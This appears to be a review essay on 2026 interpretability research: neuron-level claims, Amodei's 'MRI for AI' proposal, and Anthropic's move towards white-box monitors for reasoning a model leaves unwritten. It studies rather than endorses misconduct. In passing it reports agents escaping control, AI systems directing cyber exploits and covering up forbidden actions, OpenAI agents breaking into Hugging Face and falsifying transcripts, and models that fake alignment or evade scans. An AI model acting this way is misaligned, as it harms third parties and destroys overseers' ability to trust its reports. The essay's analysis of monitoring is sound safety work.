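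The most detailed technical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more. The same happened in the other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models. Explaining what a model does on one token therefore involves more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is readable.

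inneratom-ai also noticed that Goodfire had left one expert, which handles every token, fully switched on. With that expert included, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% implied by the headline result. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. It is unclear whether that applies to the model Goodfire used.

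Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, largely agreed with Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It added the word "John" in both cases, although its activations alone would suggest polysemanticity. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a weaker claim than saying each neuron has one job, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related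 to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness DeepMind had also found in sparse autoencoders.

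The essay's title refers to whole networks, but its audit counts only MLP neurons. Even if those neurons are free of superposition, other parts of a transformer may not be. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs to compress information much more, but not in the MLPs, where interference would cause too much noise. The field has not settled the matter. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe individual neurons as often polysemantic and treat this as a reason to look for other units.

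### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

Most readers learned of the essay through reactions to it. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that quoted one researcher calling the essay a major moment in scientific history and another calling it the most important AI paper of the year. The timing helped the essay's reception, since it appeared after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control and companies badly wanted better ways to monitor them.

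Other researchers were much less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

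"Little more than a hunch" was too harsh even in October, given the retrained models and the test on 200 neurons, and the companion paper has since added better evidence. Hilton's objection is harder to answer, but his figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose job somebody can describe and Hilton's figure is for how much of the computation anybody can explain.

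A simple calculation can give a percentage as small as Hilton's. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, so an explanation that accounted for 28 of them would cover just under 0.01%. A diagram with 28 parts is already a lot for a person to follow, and it would explain only one token. According to Leo Gao, existing methods score exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. A model could therefore be 90%, 0.01% or 0% understood, depending on how understanding is measured.

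The small share of poles not understood in the audit also matters. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.6 million poles. If 2 to 4% of those poles were not understood, as in Qwen, that would leave about 50,000 to 100,000, more than enough to contain a mechanism that a safety auditor would want to find.

### A fully labelled network that nobody can predict

Suppose a small network decides whether a chatbot should refuse a medical question. It has three neurons, and every label is correct:

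- p is active when somebody asks for a dose.
- q is active when the message mentions a child.
- r is active when the writer seems to be a nurse.

The network refuses if 2p + q − 3r is above zero. Two users, both apparently nurses, ask for the dose of a medicine for a child. For the first, the activations are p = 1, q = 1 and r = 0.9, so the total is 2 + 1 − 2.7 = 0.3 and the network refuses. The second user's vocabulary is slightly more professional, which raises r to 1.1. The total is then 2 + 1 − 3.3 = −0.3, so the network answers.

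This network is 100% understood by the audit's standard, but someone who has only the labels would expect the same decision both times, because all three neurons are strongly active in both cases. Knowing that p and q push towards refusal and r pushes against it doesn't help, since the decision depends on how large the activations are and how heavily the network weighs them.

The labels also contain nothing that a person couldn't get by reading the two messages. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both of Goodfire's texts, testingthewaters (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The author asks Goodfire to try this on unfamiliar material, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

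One can work out what three neurons do together by writing down the weights and doing the sum, but in a large model small errors in the descriptions add up. Suppose a person could use labels to predict each neuron's effect on the choice between two words to within about 0.01, and that the errors were independent. Across 286,000 neurons, the typical total error would be about 5.3 (0.01 × √286,000). For comparison, when GPT-2 small chose between "Mary" and "John", the average difference between their scores was 3.56. The 0.01 is invented, and real errors might partly cancel or pile up, but descriptions that are very good for individual neurons can still be useless for predicting what hundreds of thousands of them do together.

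Tracing a circuit can still be much faster when its parts already have reliable descriptions, and DeepTech深科技 reports that Goodfire's agents have examined up to 100,000 attribution graphs in this way. On the first section's scale of four claims, descriptions of neurons mainly support the first, that a property can be read from the activations. Experiments that switch neurons off support the second. Explaining a behaviour takes a further step, and neither the essay nor its companion yet explains a whole model's behaviour.

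### A working hypothesis in the headlines

Cammarata calls his text "an informal research essay and working hypothesis". MIT Technology Review's headline called it "the explosive claim that's upended the AI world". DeepTech深科技 claimed in its headline that 90% of neurons' functions can be explained, but its article noted that nobody had independently reproduced the results and that the essay had not disproved superposition. 雷峰网 announced that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The 99% figure comes from the last layer of an image model, so it would mislead readers about both the number and the kind of network.

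The sweeping claims in the press come partly from the essay itself. Its title, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", is a flat statement about every network, and its subtitle says that "we can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters. The essay does say that the exact figure depends on thresholds, but most of the detail is in a footnote to a 26,000-word text. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata has since said that some people took his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

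## The promised "MRI for AI" and Anthropic's change of priorities

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic published its attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers were trying to build the equivalent of an MRI scan, one that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He said he would bet strongly on a reliable version within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Twenty months after the essay, the company's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully.

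### The case for a scan

Amodei starts from the point that nobody writes the procedure a model follows. Developers can test how a model behaves, but that is a poor way to find out whether it is deceptive. Amodei compares it to looking for terrorists by asking people if they are terrorists. He also thinks seeing inside models might let companies block all jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time. It might also make models usable for work such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

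In the long run, he wants a "brain scan" for the most advanced models that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as a doctor might order an MRI before and after prescribing a drug.

Amodei acknowledged how little of this existed. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. That would put the share found at about 3%, or nearer 1% excluding features that never became active. Researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions. He also said that even a complete list of concepts and circuits would leave a gap between theory and practical use.

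To start closing that gap, Anthropic ran an experiment in which a red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks. Several blue teams then tried to find the flaw. More than one succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

This is encouraging, but the blue teams knew there was something to find, so they had good reason to keep looking. Someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop. It is also hard to tell how much the tools contributed. In *AuditBench*, the tools that did best didn't use the models' internals.

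Amodei's main worry was that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, years before the scan. He therefore wanted more researchers to join the field, governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls to keep advanced chips from China. He argued that a lead of one or two years over China could decide whether the scan would work in time. But he opposed making scans compulsory for now, because nobody knew what companies should be required to do.

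### What a clean scan would have to mean

People who get a medical scan usually hope to hear that nothing is wrong. A scan of an AI model could support that conclusion only if it covered the whole model and its error rates were known.

A simple calculation shows why coverage matters so much. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model contains some harmful mechanism. They have a scan that can read a fraction c of the model's computation. Within that fraction it never misses the mechanism, and it never raises a false alarm. If the scan comes back clean, the probability that the mechanism is there anyway is

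0.1 × (1 − c) / (0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9).

With 30% coverage, the answer is 7.2%, so the clean result barely changes the estimate. The answer falls to 1.1% with 90% coverage and 0.11% with 99%. The formula also depends on the mechanism being equally likely to be anywhere in the network. If harmful behaviour tends to depend on the parts that are hardest to read, a clean result would be much less reassuring, even with 90% coverage.

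A scan's error rates are how often it misses a problem and how often it reports one that isn't there. Radiologists can measure both by comparing scans with what surgeons or pathologists later find. Interpretability researchers can do the same for flaws they planted themselves, but they have very few cases of naturally arising deception with a confirmed cause.

One of the few measured rates comes from Anthropic, where researchers used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* treats this 4% as the method's noise floor. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and nobody knows how often the method misses real suspicion.

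Even a 4% false-positive rate would be high for a monitor that looks for something rare. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and flags 4% of the harmless ones would raise 90 correct alarms and about 4,000 false ones in 100,000 sessions. Only about one alarm in 45 would be correct.

The medical comparison doesn't extend to treatment because a model, unlike a tumour, might learn to hide from the scanner if developers train it against the scan. Critics raised the same worry about Goodfire. Amodei addresses it in a footnote, where he says interpretability should work like a test set, the held-back examples that researchers use to check a trained model. He advises companies to be very hesitant about training production models directly on interpretability results, and not to consult those results too often during one training run.

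Repeated scanning can let a flawed model through even if no model learns to hide its flaws. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, all with the same flaw, and the scan has an independent 10% chance of missing it in each version. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A company that released the first version to pass would therefore probably release a flawed model.

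### From an essay to a breakthrough

In January 2026, MIT Technology Review (2026) put mechanistic interpretability on its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. In its announcement, the magazine described the listed technologies as "redefining how we live and work", which was not true of a field whose most practical results were a handful of audits inside AI companies. Google DeepMind's team had given up on complete reverse-engineering six weeks earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The research of the previous two years was new enough to deserve attention, but "breakthrough technology" suggests a tool that already works.

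*The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, introduces the field as the science of "reading an AI's mind" and describes the hope of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty and redesigning them. This is a fair account of what many researchers hoped for, but it assumes that dishonesty has circuits of its own.

In August, Bergmann (2026) went further in an article on IBM's website, *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, presenting the research as a way to understand how language models think and "when we can trust them". He carefully explained that Anthropic had drawn an analogy with a theory of conscious thought and had not claimed that Claude is conscious. His statement about trust needed at least as much care, because an innocent list of words from the lens doesn't prove that a model is trustworthy.

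The clearest popular statement of this limit is on a personal blog. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) writes that looking inside a model is better at finding a problem "than at ruling one out", and that even a clean reading could be falsely reassuring. Phrases like "MRI for AI" are easier to repeat than such caveats, but Amodei's own essay was also more careful than much of what followed it. He said how small a share of concepts had been found and called the practice of AI scanning "nascent and undeveloped".

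### What Anthropic's team changed

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly on breaking models down into understandable components and describing how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has spent the past year moving towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is turning out to be tractable.

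The team now concentrates on two practical jobs: detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise from their training, but no longer only at the level of small components.

Most of Lindsey's reasons are about why interpretability is needed. Developers currently monitor models largely by reading what they write, including their written reasoning. This works less well if a model can do more of its reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

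There are also more incidents to investigate. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", or what in the situation led it to act as it did. Lindsey's team has worked extensively on such cases, including one during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also wants to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's later behaviour.

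Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article on the update, describes how the team looks for root causes. Researchers change the context, sample many new responses from the model, examine its activations, and try to locate the components involved. AI agents have made some early progress on the last step.

The first two steps don't require access to the model's internals. If a model hides a mistake in 30 of 100 attempts, but in only 5 of 100 after someone deletes one sentence from its instructions, that sentence evidently matters. Looking inside the model can then help explain why, and help determine whether other sentences might have the same effect.

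Sina also presents the new direction as part of a move towards proving that a model will not do anything dangerous. Root-cause analysis can't prove this, because it starts from a failure that someone has already noticed.

### Monitors for unwritten reasoning

Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Researchers call these white-box monitors because they use the model's internal activations, whereas black-box monitors use only its outputs and written reasoning. Sparse autoencoder features can also help with monitoring. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes from June, mentions using features found in one troubling transcript as probes to check other transcripts.

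Lindsey says that white-box monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still be worth running because, as Sina reports, they help to catch problems that black-box monitoring misses. In a hypothetical case, black-box monitoring catches 80 of 100 harmful actions, and a white-box monitor catches 30, including 6 that black-box monitoring missed. Together they catch 86, but the white-box monitor alone would miss 70.

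Reliability is hard to achieve partly because natural language autoencoders can produce made-up claims, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. The drawback of features is their number. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words rather than anything relevant to safety. Anthropic's June notes call studying transcripts this way "unwieldy".

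One of those notes, by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, describes a possible remedy. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. If 100 features are active on each token of a 1,000-token reply, an ordinary autoencoder produces 100,000 activations to examine, while one trained on the averages produces 100 for the whole reply if the same number of features are active.

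In one example, a chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is the information a monitor would need. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for ordinary features.

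Averaging can also hide a feature that is active only briefly. A feature with a strength of 10 on 5 tokens and 0 on the other 995 averages only 0.05. A monitor that uses only averages could easily miss a plan that appeared for a few words in a long reply.

Such tools seem to have played no part in the investigation of one of the most serious incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from the message board the agents had used. Henry found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's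 51-page account.

The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Evidence from inside the model would have been valuable here, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

Apparently nobody tried interpretability in this case, so the case is not evidence that it failed. OpenAI concluded that simply monitoring the written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if the monitoring system had been running. Henry attributes the gap partly to immature tools, citing DeepMind's view that most techniques work poorly on large models doing long tasks in complex environments.

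### Searching for deception and finding none

In a survey published a month before Anthropic's update, Barez and colleagues examined whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow. Deceptive behaviour may then go undetected, and safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail without warning. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that matter most.

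Barez and colleagues don't think behavioural methods are enough either. Training a model on human feedback and having testers try to provoke bad behaviour are not robust against a model that behaves well only because it has learned to appear aligned. They therefore treat interpretability as one method among many. The risks they discuss include false confidence from partial or incorrect explanations, failures once a system is in use, malicious exploitation, and time and money taken from other safety work.

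False confidence is most tempting when a search for something alarming finds nothing. Auditors might look for a "deception circuit" by making attribution graphs for 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. If the model deceives on one prompt in 100,000, the chance that the mechanism is active in even one graph is about 1%. If only a quarter of the graphs gave satisfying insight, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the chance of getting a useful graph of the deception would be about 0.25%.

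Auditors would do better by choosing suspicious prompts, but they can't test a trigger they haven't thought of. In the experiment with models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, an audit that used only prompts giving the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

There may also be no separate circuit for deception. To deceive somebody, a model must work out what that person believes, predict how they will react, and choose its words accordingly. An honest model needs the same abilities to write a detective story or explain a fraud. Researchers could correctly label every component behind these abilities and still miss the deception, because it would come from how the model combines them.

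Neel Nanda, in a passage Henry quotes, is optimistic that interpretability can help to demonstrate misalignment, but says that failing to do so "tells us little". Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that a model is dangerous. A single well-tested case of a model planning to deceive its developers would be important even if the researchers understood only 1% of the network. The scan Amodei described would also have to justify concluding that a model is safe, which is much harder.

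### The 2025 forecast so far

Amodei's forecast of a reliable scan within five to ten years can't be judged yet, because the period runs from 2030 to 2035. But the forecast assumed that interpretability would continue on its "current trajectory" after the progress with features and circuits, and Anthropic's team has since changed its priorities. If the scan arrives on time, it will probably depend on methods that Amodei did not discuss in the essay, such as tools that describe activations in words.

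The goal for 2027 looks doubtful. Tools that could reliably detect most problems would be a natural primary line of defence, but Anthropic's own researchers said in December 2026 that theirs are not ready for that. The goal is also hard to check, because calculating the share of a model's problems that a tool detects requires knowing how many problems the model has. Anthropic could fairly claim progress if its tools regularly found serious problems that other methods missed, but that would be less than the essay promised.

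The essay combined two aims, to reveal a model's workings fully and to diagnose its problems. The team is now pursuing the second more directly, so the change of priorities is not simply an admission of defeat. Lindsey's reasons also fit Amodei's warning of a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. A method that helps next year is more useful than a complete theory in 2035, because models have begun to cause incidents that need explaining and their written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide.

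The team changed course both because the need was growing and because a full account of a model was still a long way off. If a full account had been within reach, that urgency would have been a strong reason to finish it, because it would have made monitoring and investigations much easier.

Amodei hoped the scan would work even on very advanced AI. According to Henry, Nanda doubts that interpretability or any other current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He still thinks that improving the safety of the systems that come before it "would be enough to justify investment".
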